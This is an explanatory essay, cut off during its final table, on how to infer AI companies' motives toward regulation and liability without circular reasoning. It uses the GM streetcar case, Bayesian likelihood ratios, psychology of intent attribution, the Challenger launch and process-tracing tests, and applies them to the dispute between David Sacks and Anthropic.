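# How to infer AI developers' motives from their behaviour without circular reasoning

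## What it means to attribute a motive, and where the reasoning becomes circular

Attributing a motive means stating a person's or organisation's reason for acting. A journalist might say, for example, that a firm fought a bill to escape lawsuits, or backed one to hurt a competitor. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) attract many such claims, often about legal liability or the timing of regulation. Direct evidence of a motive is scarce, because outsiders can't read people's minds and seldom see internal papers. But they can see who gained, and much commentary on AI developers starts from there. So did a long argument about American streetcars, which historians have had fifty years to examine.

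### The General Motors streetcar case

Around the time of the First World War, almost every American town of more than 10,000 people had a streetcar system. By 1970 almost all the streetcars were gone. General Motors (GM), which made both buses and cars, benefited from the change. In the 1930s and 1940s it had invested in National City Lines, a holding company that bought local transit systems and replaced many of their streetcars with buses. In 1973 an antitrust lawyer, Bradford Snell, argued that this was part of a plan. *Kennedy, 60 Minutes, and Roger Rabbit* (Bianco, 1998) summarises his theory that GM pushed buses on cities because it expected passengers to dislike them, give up on public transport and buy cars. A US Senate subcommittee printed Snell's report with its hearings, and the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* later used a version of the story as its plot.

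People who believe the theory often cite a criminal conviction from 1949, which was for something narrower than the theory claims. In *The Streetcar Conspiracy*, a letter to the editor of American Heritage, a transport planner wrote that the Justice Department had verified the plot by winning its case. A grand jury had indicted GM and eight other companies on two counts, and Bianco points out that neither alleged a conspiracy to destroy mass transit. The trial jury acquitted the defendants of conspiring to take control of a large number of transit companies, but convicted them of conspiring to eliminate competition in the sale of buses and supplies to the companies that National City Lines controlled. The court fined GM $5,000 and its treasurer $1. In the parallel civil suit, Judge Hoffman's *Final Judgment and Decree* (1955) voided three of Standard Oil of California's supply contracts and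 otherwise found for the defendants.

The decline of streetcars began too early and spread too widely for GM to have been the main cause. American streetcar ridership fell from 13.8 billion in 1920 to 11.8 billion in 1929, according to Slater's *General Motors and the Demise of Streetcars* (1997). By 1929, a fifth of American cities with public transport already ran only buses. GM didn't start converting streetcar companies to buses until 1932. British operators, with whom GM had no dealings, abandoned 18 street railways by 1930 and another 39 over the rest of the decade. The historian Robert Post writes in American Heritage's *The Myth Behind the Streetcar's Revival* that the companies in the alleged plot gained control of about sixty of some six hundred American transit systems, yet nearly all six hundred had switched to buses by the 1960s.

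Bianco attributes the decline of streetcars mostly to public policy. City franchises required transit companies to run unprofitable routes and pay for modernisation, while passengers moved to the suburbs and began driving to shops and evenings out. A company short of cash could buy a bus for $1,000 to $10,000, but a modern streetcar cost $14,000 or more. Slater, a businessman who dislikes regulation, thinks buses would have replaced streetcars even sooner if cities had let them compete. The economist David St. Clair, however, broadly supported Snell in the 1980s, and the historian Nicholas Dagen Bloom, whose book is the subject of Common Edge's *Why Mass Transit in America Disappeared*, lists collusion by car companies as one cause among several.

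Even Slater, the most hostile of Snell's critics, concedes that GM "obviously" sought to replace streetcars with buses. He and Snell disagree about whether that mattered. From 1939 GM bought National City Lines stock at above-market prices, and in return National City Lines promised to buy set shares of its new equipment from its backers and to buy nothing that ran on electricity. There is also disagreement about why GM did this. The transit analyst David Jones, whose account Bianco sets against Snell's, thinks GM simply wanted to sell diesel buses. Financing National City Lines gave GM a customer at a time when transit companies distrusted the new diesel engine. A GM vice president testified in 1955 that only seven operators would take it in the first year.

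Whether GM wanted to sell buses or to kill off transit, it would have made much the same investments and contracts through most of the 1930s and 1940s. A few facts fit the bus-selling motive better. GM kept improving its buses, adding an automatic transmission in the 1930s and air suspension in 1953, which would be odd if it wanted passengers to dislike them, though it also had to compete with other bus makers. Post also notes that the supposed conspirators equipped some Los Angeles lines with new streetcars. The disappearance of the streetcar, which prompted the conspiracy theory, fits both motives equally well.

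### Whether, why and with what effect

The theory treats three questions as one: whether the company wanted the outcome, why it wanted it, and whether its actions caused it. A company can want a result and do nothing about it, cause a result that nobody there wanted, or lobby hard for something that was going to happen anyway. The evidence supports the claim that GM wanted streetcars replaced. Its reason is disputed, though bus sales are the more likely one, and the evidence suggests its actions played a small part in the national decline.

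People often use the words *interest*, *motive* and *influence* loosely, but they need fixed meanings to keep separate questions from being confused. An *interest* is whatever would benefit a company, whether or not anyone there is pursuing it. GM had an interest in the decline of the streetcar in 1920, before it had done anything to bring that about. A *motive* is the reason a person or company acts, as distinct from the action's effects. One test is whether the company would have acted differently without that reason. *Influence* is a change in an outcome caused by the company's action. It is separate from motive because a lobbyist with bad intentions may achieve nothing.

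Attributing a single motive to a company is a simplification, because executives may back the same decision for different reasons. A general counsel may oppose a bill because she fears lawsuits, while a researcher opposes it because he thinks it is badly drafted. A claim about the company's motive is best read as a claim about the reason that was decisive among the people with the power to make the decision, and there may be more than one such reason. GM's managers, for example, could have wanted to sell buses at first and cars later, so evidence that they wanted bus sales is not automatically evidence against their wanting car sales.

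Companies can seldom choose freely in politics, so two further terms matter. A *preference* is what a company would choose if it faced no political constraint. A *strategic position* is what it says it supports, given what it thinks it can get. For example, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei 2025) that the company had long favoured a single federal standard over a patchwork of state laws. It still supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, arguing that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. On that account, its support for SB 53 is a strategic position, and an observer who inferred that Anthropic wanted state regulation most would be wrong. The federal standard may be a strategic position too, because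 what a company says publicly about its preferences can also depend on what it thinks it can get.

### Benefit taken as proof of motive

The popular version of the streetcar story concludes that GM planned the disappearance of streetcars because GM gained from it, and then uses that plan to explain why they disappeared. This is *circular attribution*, in which the outcome is the only evidence for the motive that is supposed to explain it. The same reasoning would show that Ford, Chrysler, the road builders and the developers of suburban housing planned it too, since they all gained.

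What a company stands to gain from a result is some evidence of its motive. Before we look at what happened, a company with a great deal to gain warrants more suspicion than one with nothing to gain. How much the outcome should then change that suspicion can be expressed as a number.

The tool for it is the *likelihood ratio*: how probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if a rival is true. Take some invented figures. An analyst thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a certain firm sought to delay a new rule. The government then delays the rule. If the firm sought the delay, the analyst reckons, a delay was 0.8 probable. If the firm did not, it was still 0.7 probable, because governments often miss their own deadlines. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.7, or about 1.14. To get the new probability, divide the chance of a delay that the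 firm sought by the chance of a delay of any kind:

(0.30 × 0.8) ÷ (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 0.33

Out of a hundred such firms, 30 would seek a delay, and 24 of those would get one. The other 70 would not seek a delay, but 49 of them would get one anyway. Only 24 of the 73 firms that got a delay would have sought it, so observing a delay raises the analyst's estimate that a firm sought it from 30 per cent to about 33 per cent.

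The firm also profited from the delay, but it would have profited just as much from a delay it had never asked for. The likelihood ratio of this observation is therefore about 1, which leaves the probability essentially unchanged. An analyst who already considered the firm's interests when choosing the 0.30, and then cites the profit as new evidence, is counting the same fact twice.

Motive and influence are separate questions, but when a company has little influence over an outcome, the outcome is weak evidence of what the company wanted. The ratio was close to 1 because the firm's efforts raised the probability of the result only from 0.7 to 0.8. Similarly, nearly every American streetcar system converted to buses, so a conversion in a city where National City Lines was in charge is weak evidence of anything about GM. If only the sixty National City Lines systems had converted, that would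 have been strong evidence that the company made the difference, and a reason to look much harder at its backers. The contracts that ruled out electric vehicles are far better evidence than the conversions, because a bus maker with no wish to displace streetcars would have had little reason to pay for such a clause. Analysts can combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their ratios, provided the pieces are independent of one another.

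### When every action confirms the motive

An analyst can also reason in a circle without relying on any outcome, by first deciding that a company acts from self-interest and then interpreting everything it does that way. The analyst would read support for AI rules as regulatory capture, an attempt to turn regulation to the company's own advantage, and opposition as evasion. Presumably, the analyst would find a self-interested explanation for silence too.

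Arguments about Anthropic have come close to this. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said it was chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had shared an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

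The charge is not circular by itself, because it can be checked. If Anthropic wants regulation in order to crush startups, it should favour rules that fall hard on small companies. Amodei's statement, published a week later without naming Sacks, addressed this point. SB 53 exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million. Anthropic supported the exemption and, Amodei wrote, had proposed an early version of it. A company bent on burdening startups would be unlikely to ask for such a clause, so the exemption is evidence against that motive, with a likelihood ratio well below 1. It is weaker evidence against other versions of the charge. Anthropic might hope to burden rivals of its own size, or to win a reputation for caution that sells products, and an exemption for small firms would not interfere with either aim. It might also have offered the exemption because the bill would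 have struggled without one.

Amodei's other argument is weaker. He wrote that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that damaging them "makes no sense for us". Like the streetcar theorists, he infers motive from interest, but he does it to rule a motive out. Neither a gain nor a loss from an outcome proves whether a company sought it. Companies sometimes hurt their own customers, and a firm can have one interest in selling to startups and another in seeing fewer of them grow into competitors.

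He also cited Anthropic's opposition to a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted down 99 to 1. A developer whose main aim was to escape regulation would have welcomed the moratorium, so opposing it counts against evasion. It does not count against capture, because a company that hoped to use state rules against its rivals would also have opposed the moratorium, as would a company sincerely worried about AI.

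A charge like Sacks's becomes circular when the person making it refuses to let such details count against it. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he repeated the charge in August 2026, still claiming that Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only it can easily meet, which would shut out other startups and open-source models. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt firms below some level of revenue or training cost, or apply only to the most capable models. Sacks could answer that a threshold protects a startup only until it grows, and that a new agency could tighten its rules later. But he also warned that an AI regulator would create "long queues" of models awaiting approval, and Anthropic's own models would be in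 those queues. The capture theory therefore has to explain why the wait would hurt Anthropic less than its competitors. It may well do so, but the explanation has to rest on evidence about the rules, not on the assumption that Anthropic must be after something.

Dayen and Stoller (2026), who are critics of the industry, attribute both support for regulation and opposition to it to the same motive. Introducing an episode of *Organized Money*, a podcast on corporate power, they asked why AI companies had suddenly come round to a federal regulatory framework, and suggested that the answer was legal liability. They gave the same reason for the industry's lobbying over Colorado's AI law, saying that companies didn't want to be liable for their products. This could well be true, since a company that fears lawsuits might consistently want a federal law that limits them and no state law that invites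 them. The claim becomes testable once it is about the contents of the bills. The federal proposals that companies back should turn out to restrict liability, and a company that backed a bill expanding its own liability would be a serious problem for the theory. One of the podcast's guests, the Colorado state representative Javier Mabrey, was closely involved in the state fight. Testimony from someone in that position about what lobbyists asked for would be evidence that doesn't depend on assuming the motive.

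According to probability theory, an analyst's confidence in a motive before a company takes a position on a bill must equal the average of what it would be after support and what it would be after opposition, weighted by how likely each is. If support for the bill makes self-interest more probable, then opposition must make it less probable. If an analyst would have become more suspicious either way, their conclusion did not depend on the company's decision. The same rule applies to a company's admirers. Someone who attributes Anthropic's support for a bill to concern for safety, and would have attributed opposition to concern that the bill was unsafe, has learned nothing about Anthropic's motives from its position.

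### Why liability and timing matter to developers

Nearly every AI developer has a real interest in limiting its liability and in delay, so it is easy to accuse one of acting for either reason. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. A developer sells one model to a very large number of people, so a single fault can produce many claims, and courts have had little time to work out how the older law of negligence and defective products applies. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over its internal documents. A liability shield, a legal rule that protects a developer from being sued for certain harms, would remove part of that risk.

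A rule that arrives a year late can miss a period in which a company's sales multiply several times over. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025, according to Amodei, and had reached $65 billion by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn cites. Delay also leaves time for a federal law that preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject.

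However, delaying regulation is not always in a developer's interest. Uncertainty about the law can hurt its business, and some customers will not buy until they know the rules. A developer that already bears the expense of publishing its safety protocols may gain more from a prompt rule that makes its rivals do the same than from another year without one.

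## Why unplanned outcomes look intended

A developer can delay a rule by accident, when its lawyers, lobbyists and engineers each do something sensible for their own reasons. From outside, the delay can look planned. Psychologists have measured some of the habits of judgement that lead people to see plans. One effect is very well established, while others have had mixed results in repeat experiments. But even an unbiased observer would sometimes be wrong, because organisations regularly produce results that no one in them chose.

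### Blame and the word "intentionally"

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to judge the chairman of an imaginary company. Some read that a vice-president proposed a programme that would raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replied that he didn't care at all about harming the environment and just wanted as much profit as possible. The programme went ahead and harmed the environment. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read about harm, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about help, 77 per cent said he had not helped it intentionally, although he was equally indifferent in both stories.

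Knobe found much the same pattern when he told 42 other people about a lieutenant who didn't care whether his order would put soldiers in the line of fire or take them out of it. Across both experiments, people gave a lot of blame for the bad side effects (an average of 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) and little praise for the good ones (1.4). The more praise or blame they gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional.

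This result has held up well. FORRT's replication database entry, *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, lists two replications, both successful. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found a wider gap than Knobe had: 90.5 per cent called the harm intentional and 7.5 per cent the help. The gap was about 11 percentage points wider among people in managerial jobs. The one contrary result is from Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, which gave 16 new scenarios to 416 Iranian students and found no such asymmetry in any of them. Only 26 students read each scenario, but an effect as large as Knobe's should show up even in groups of that size, so the scenarios or the population may explain the difference.

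Philosophers disagree about whether the people who call the harm intentional are making a mistake. In *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, Quillien and German propose that people call a result intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it to happen, or not to happen. On that definition the answers are reasonable, because an ordinary amount of concern for the environment would have stopped the harmful programme but changed nothing about the helpful one.

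They still do not identify the chairman's motive, which was profit in both stories. Suppose a developer fights a bill because compliance would be expensive, knowing that the bill's defeat will also leave injured users with no easy way to sue. Most people would probably say the developer intentionally left those users without a remedy. They may be right, but it does not follow that the developer fought the bill to escape lawsuits.

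Some psychologists make the broader claim that people assume intent by default. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, showed people sentences about actions that can be deliberate or accidental, such as "He set the house on fire". People who had to answer quickly judged more of the actions to be intentional. She concluded that people first see intent and need further thought to override that reaction. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, also compared hurried and unhurried judgements but found no such difference. Their participants were faster to call an action unintentional than intentional.

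Brotherton and French (2015), in *Intention Seekers*, asked 102 students to describe what came to mind when they read twelve of Rosset's more ambiguous sentences. On average, the 86 students whose answers they analysed took the action to be deliberate in 7.5 of the twelve. A high count isn't necessarily an error, because the sentences were invented and have no true answer. Students who saw more intent were slightly more inclined to believe in conspiracies, with a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. The study is thin support for the idea that everyone starts by assuming a plan.

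### Knowing how things turned out

Someone who explains a company's conduct after the event already knows the result. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) tested how that knowledge affects judgement. One of his histories, retold in the essay *Hindsight bias*, described an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Five groups of students read it and estimated how probable each of four endings had been. Four of the groups were each told that a different ending had really happened. Students who weren't told the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57 per cent. The students were largely unaware that knowing the result had affected their estimates. In later experiments, people overestimated both what they would have known beforehand and what others had known.

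Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations). In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no reliable difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. Hundreds of papers report hindsight bias in other settings, so the bias is probably real, but its size varies with the task.

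Hindsight matters for judgements of motive because a company can't plan an outcome that it doesn't think its actions could cause. A reader who knows that American streetcars disappeared may easily suppose that General Motors could see this coming in the 1930s, and then that it bought into transit companies to make it happen.

Outcomes also affect how people rate the decision itself. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students a set of medical cases. In one, a physician chose heart surgery for a man of 55, knowing that 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment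 with 692 people and found a larger effect, which appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

Participants in these experiments judged how well someone had decided, not why. But Baron and Hershey note in passing that a result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, though not to what they valued. In the earlier calculation, a delayed rule slightly raised the probability that a firm had sought the delay only because the analyst didn't know what the firm had done. Once an analyst knows exactly what a firm did and what it expected to happen, whether the attempt succeeded is no further evidence of what it wanted.

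### Seeing one mind in an organisation

Knobe's story is about one chairman, but Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, found the same asymmetry for groups. People were readier to see a group's side effects as intended when they were harmful than when they were helpful, and readier to blame the group than to praise it. The pattern remained when people attributed the intention to the group as a whole and not to each of its members, which Michael and Szigeti take as evidence that ordinary people think of groups as having their own intentions.

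According to *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* (Waytz and Young, 2012), the more mind people attribute to a group, the less they attribute to the individuals in it. If so, someone used to asking what a company wants may be slow to ask which of its executives wanted it and whether the others agreed.

Governments make a similar mistake about each other. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that decision-makers commonly see an opponent's behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. Officials know how muddled their own government can be, but they see only another government's final actions. When those actions hurt them, they tend to assume the harm was intended, and they overestimate how much the other side was thinking about them.

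An episode in the Vietnam War shows how an unplanned outcome can look intended. On 2 and 4 December 1966, American aircraft bombed targets near Hanoi while Polish diplomats were trying to arrange secret peace talks. The raids would naturally have looked like deliberate pressure to the North Vietnamese. But Washington had approved the targets weeks earlier, bad weather had delayed the aircraft, and few of the people managing the bombing knew about the diplomacy. More raids followed on 13 and 14 December, after the Poles had complained and some of President Johnson's own advisers had urged him to hold off. By then Johnson knew how Hanoi would read the bombing, so coincidence doesn't explain these later raids. Jervis's evidence also comes from historical cases, which can show that observers mistake coincidence for intent, but not how often.

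### Allison's three models

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways. The first model treats a government as a single rational actor and explains its action by finding a goal the action would have served. Most commentary on AI companies works like this. The second model treats the action as the output of organisations following their standard procedures. In the third, the action results from bargaining between officials with different jobs, interests and amounts of power, and may be something none of them originally wanted.

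Allison asks why the Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy but then built the launch sites without camouflage, which let American spy planes photograph them. An analyst using the first model has to find a purpose for this, perhaps that Moscow wanted Washington to see the missiles. The second model's explanation is that the units in charge of shipping were good at secrecy, while the construction crews built the sites as they did at home, where they had never needed to hide them. The third model fits the American response better. The military chiefs wanted an air strike, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for a blockade. Kennedy's decision to order a blockade came out of a week of argument in which several people changed their minds.

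An AI developer's late safety report could have several explanations. The company may have held it back to avoid scrutiny. Its lawyers may take six weeks to review every document, whatever it contains. Or the safety team may have wanted to publish in March and the product team in June, and they settled on May.

Stephen Krasner objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that Allison's approach excuses leaders too easily, because presidents appoint the heads of agencies and can overrule them on matters they care about. The objection also applies to companies, perhaps more strongly, since a chief executive can usually change a procedure faster than a president can. If executives know that slow legal review keeps bad news out of the papers and decide to leave it slow, the next delay is partly their choice. But an analyst would need evidence that they knew this and that they left the review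 slow for that reason.

### Explaining conduct by its benefits

Philosophers call an explanation functional if it explains a practice by the good it does for someone. Jon Elster attacked the careless use of such explanations in *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982). Benefits come after the conduct that produces them, so they cannot explain it unless something connects the two. Either somebody foresaw the benefit and acted to get it, or there is a feedback loop through which the benefit keeps the practice going. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), Elster complained that social scientists usually assume the loop rather than demonstrate it.

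Competition can make an unplanned outcome look intended. Suppose several developers differ, by chance, in how much they publish about their models' failures. Those that publish little give plaintiffs less evidence, lose fewer lawsuits and grow faster, and new companies copy their habits. After ten years, most of the industry publishes little because doing so limits liability, though nobody chose it for that reason.

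G. A. Cohen, whose defence of Marx's theory of history depended on functional explanations, replied that people can have good grounds for such an explanation before they know the mechanism. Naturalists had reason to believe that animals have many of their features because those features are useful, long before Darwin explained how. The evidence would be that, across many cases, the practice appears where it would bring the benefit and is absent where it would not. Elster answered that a third factor might produce the same pattern.

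Cohen's reply allows benefits to count as evidence only when there are enough cases to compare, so it doesn't help someone with a single case, such as one company and one delayed bill. It also doesn't establish a motive, because a practice can exist thanks to its benefits without anyone having planned it, just as an animal's fur does. To infer an intention from a functional explanation, an analyst still has to find the person who foresaw the benefit and acted to bring it about.

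### When a group has a reason of its own

Suppose a board of three directors must decide whether to oppose a bill. They agree that either of two reasons would be enough: the bill would expose the company to ruinous lawsuits, or it would make the company's models less safe.

| | Ruinous lawsuits? | Less safe models? | Oppose the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Director B | No | Yes | Yes |
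| Director C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The board opposes the bill by two votes to one, although a majority rejects each of the reasons for doing so. An observer can't tell from the vote whether the company acted to avoid liability. Director A voted for that reason, Director B voted for the other, and neither could have carried the decision alone. If the directors had voted on the two reasons first and let those results decide the company's position, it would not have opposed the bill.

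Christian List and Philip Pettit base their account of collective intention on puzzles like this. In 2002 they proved that no voting rule can guarantee consistent group judgements on connected questions if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, counts all members equally and treats every question the same way. To guarantee consistency, a group has to give up one of these conditions, for instance by voting on the reasons first and deriving its conclusion from them. In *Group Agency* (2011) they argue that a group is an agent in its own right when it is organised to form beliefs and goals, keep them coherent over time and act on them.

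On this view, a company can have a motive that most of its directors do not share. If the board has adopted a policy of minimising legal exposure, and staff actually test decisions against it, then limiting liability is the company's reason. Other philosophers regard talk of group intentions as shorthand for the intentions of individuals. An investigator does not have to settle this disagreement, because on either view she needs to examine how the organisation reaches its decisions and which reasons counted in the decision at issue.

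### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings had failed to seal in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching. They told managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center that they had no experience with the rings below 53°F (12°C), and forecasters expected a night well below freezing. The Marshall managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's executives asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended launch.

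Before the Challenger accident, NASA was behind on an ambitious schedule and short of money, and many people concluded that its managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the timetable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied corporate misconduct, at first suspected much the same, because the presidential commission's report seemed to describe a classic case of managers breaking safety rules under pressure. She spent most of a decade testing this idea against NASA's internal documents, transcripts of investigators' interviews and her own interviews, and published the result as *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

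If the managers had knowingly traded safety for schedule, we would expect them to have believed that the launch was unusually dangerous, and we would expect signs that they bent the rules or hid what they knew. Vaughan found that most of the apparent violations were not violations. The commission had criticised Lawrence Mulloy, a manager at Marshall, for repeatedly waiving a formal launch constraint meant to address the O-ring problem. But NASA's rules allowed waivers, and Mulloy had followed the procedure and recorded each one. Engineers had also reported the O-ring damage in NASA's preflight reviews.

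Vaughan's own explanation starts with the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, when hot gas eroded an O-ring. The design didn't allow for any erosion. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall investigated, calculated that the ring would have sealed even with much worse damage, noted that a second ring sat behind it, and classed the risk as acceptable. The shuttle flew again safely. When erosion returned, they again formally recognised a higher risk, analysed it, formally accepted it and launched. Each acceptance became a precedent for the next. By 1985 they expected some erosion, and damage that would have alarmed them in 1981 looked routine. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

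NASA's engineering culture also shaped the argument on the evening before Challenger's launch, because it demanded numbers, especially from anyone who wanted to change an accepted position. Thiokol's engineers could show that the coldest launch so far had let the most soot past an O-ring, but soot had also got past one on a flight at 75°F, and they couldn't calculate how much worse a colder launch would be. They had also accepted the O-ring risk before earlier flights, so their new advice against launching looked weak and inconsistent to the managers at Marshall. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. A manager determined to launch at any risk would probably not have given the contractor a veto. Senior NASA officials, who made the final decision, never heard about the dispute.

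Vaughan thinks the schedule did matter. In her account, years of pressure from Congress and NASA's leaders had made it normal to keep flying while engineers worked on known problems. By the time the managers looked at the O-rings, they already regarded this trade-off as part of good practice and did not have to make it consciously.

Vaughan's evidence is strong for the Marshall managers and weaker for Thiokol. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer", and several facts support this. The reversal came after about half an hour of private discussion, with no new data. In that discussion a senior executive, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Six months earlier one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had written to Lund that an O-ring failure could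 cost lives. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation. Vaughan reads the meeting as the usual way of settling a disagreement among engineers, with managers making the decision. That is possible, but such a quick reversal is more likely if the executives wanted to please NASA than if they were only following routine. Even if they did want to please NASA, that would not show that they expected the crew to die.

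In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up after foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing, and the investigating board found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes in much the same way. This supports Vaughan's account, though not independently, since the board drew on her work. Her explanation is also open to misuse, because almost any misconduct can be redescribed as culture, and a company that knowingly does wrong has every reason to prefer that description. Vaughan's version is convincing because she began with the opposite theory, worked out what it implied and checked the records for evidence of it.

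### Who decided, with what authority and why

Suppose a developer's lobbyist asks legislators to delay a new rule by a year. To justify writing that the company intended to delay regulation, a researcher needs to know who decided to ask for the delay. It may have been the chief executive, the policy team, or the lobbyist improvising in a meeting. A trade association may have asked for the delay on behalf of forty members, some of which never read the request.

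The person who decided must also have had the authority to commit the company, through a formal role or with superiors' approval. Superiors who find out later and leave the request in place share some responsibility for it, as Krasner's objection implies. A junior employee's email shows what that employee thought, but it is evidence about the company only if it can be connected to someone who could act on it.

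The reason for a decision is usually the hardest part to establish. A benefit that the decision-makers foresaw, or even welcomed, was not their reason if they would have done the same without it. If the policy team asked for the extra year because the technical standards were not ready, and would have asked for it even if the rule had cost the company nothing, then they requested a delay, but not to avoid the rule. A document that seems to record the reason can also be misleading, as the Ford Pinto memo was.

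These tests give different results for the two organisations in the Challenger case. At Marshall, we know who made the decisions and what authority they had, and the records suggest that they did not knowingly sacrifice safety to keep to the schedule. At Thiokol, four executives with the authority to speak for the company changed its advice, quite possibly to keep a customer happy. Outsiders have far less evidence than this about most decisions at AI companies.

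## Making rival motives predict different things, and weighing the evidence

When Vaughan checked her first theory against NASA's records, she was doing what political scientists call *process tracing*, which means testing explanations of a single case against evidence about the steps that led to its outcome. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) teaches the method partly through Nina Tannenwald's study of why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in crises after the Second World War. Tannenwald thought that public horror at the bomb had grown into a taboo among policymakers. The rival explanations were that American leaders feared retaliation, or that the weapons had little military use. All three explanations fit American restraint, so she searched official documents, memoirs and biographies for evidence of how the decisions were made.

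### From a suspicion to a set of predictions

In a hypothetical case, an AI lab promises a safety report on its new model for March and publishes it in July. A journalist suspects that the lab was avoiding liability.

She should start by stating her suspicion precisely and listing rival explanations. She suspects that executives held the report back because they feared plaintiffs would use it in court. One rival explanation is that a competitor was about to release a model, so executives moved the safety team onto their own next model and let the report wait. Another is that the team had too few people to finish by March, and nobody chose to delay anything. A list of motives should nearly always include a possibility like this, because organisations often produce results that no one in them intended.

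How strongly evidence supports a suspected motive depends on which alternative explanation it is compared with. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is weak evidence of guilt if the only other plausible killer is the suspect's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. It is strong evidence if the other candidate is a stranger, because the glove would then be much less likely to turn up if the suspect were innocent. Similarly, a lawyer's edits to the safety report point towards liability avoidance much more strongly if the alternative is a staff shortage than if it is a legal department that edits everything.

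Next she works out what each explanation predicts about evidence other than the lateness. If executives feared lawsuits, lawyers should have had a say in the timing, and the passages about risk should have shrunk from one draft to the next. If they were racing a competitor, the delay should have begun around the time they heard about the competitor's plans. If the team was short of people, its other work should have been late too, including documents that carry no legal risk. That last prediction is especially useful because a company worried only about lawsuits would have had no reason to delay those documents.

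She should write down these predictions, with rough probabilities, before she looks at the evidence. People who know a result often overestimate how predictable it was, and a journalist who has just read an email from the company's lawyers will easily believe that her theory predicted it. A dated list also makes failed predictions harder to forget. Probability theory doesn't require this order, because evidence has the same force whether she works out the predictions before or after seeing it. If she thinks of a new explanation halfway through, Fairfield and Charman advise adding it to the explanations being compared and starting the calculation again.

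She also needs to ask whether she would have found the evidence if it existed. An outsider who finds no incriminating email learns almost nothing, because she would probably have found none whichever explanation was true. If a court had made the company hand over all its emails, finding no incriminating ones would matter a great deal.

### Van Evera's four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test that evidence can provide. Collier classifies them by whether passing is necessary for accepting a hypothesis and whether it is sufficient. Necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree, which likelihood ratios can express. Every test has two ratios, one for finding the evidence and one for not finding it. The probabilities below are invented and compare liability avoidance with a single rival motive.

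| Test | Example of evidence for liability avoidance | Probability if true | Probability if rival is true | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A lawyer attended the planning meetings | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | Executives knew in March that the report described something people might sue over | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | An executive wrote that the report must wait until a court hearing was over | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |
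| Doubly decisive | Executives must log their reasons for any delay, and the confidential log gives fear of lawsuits | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

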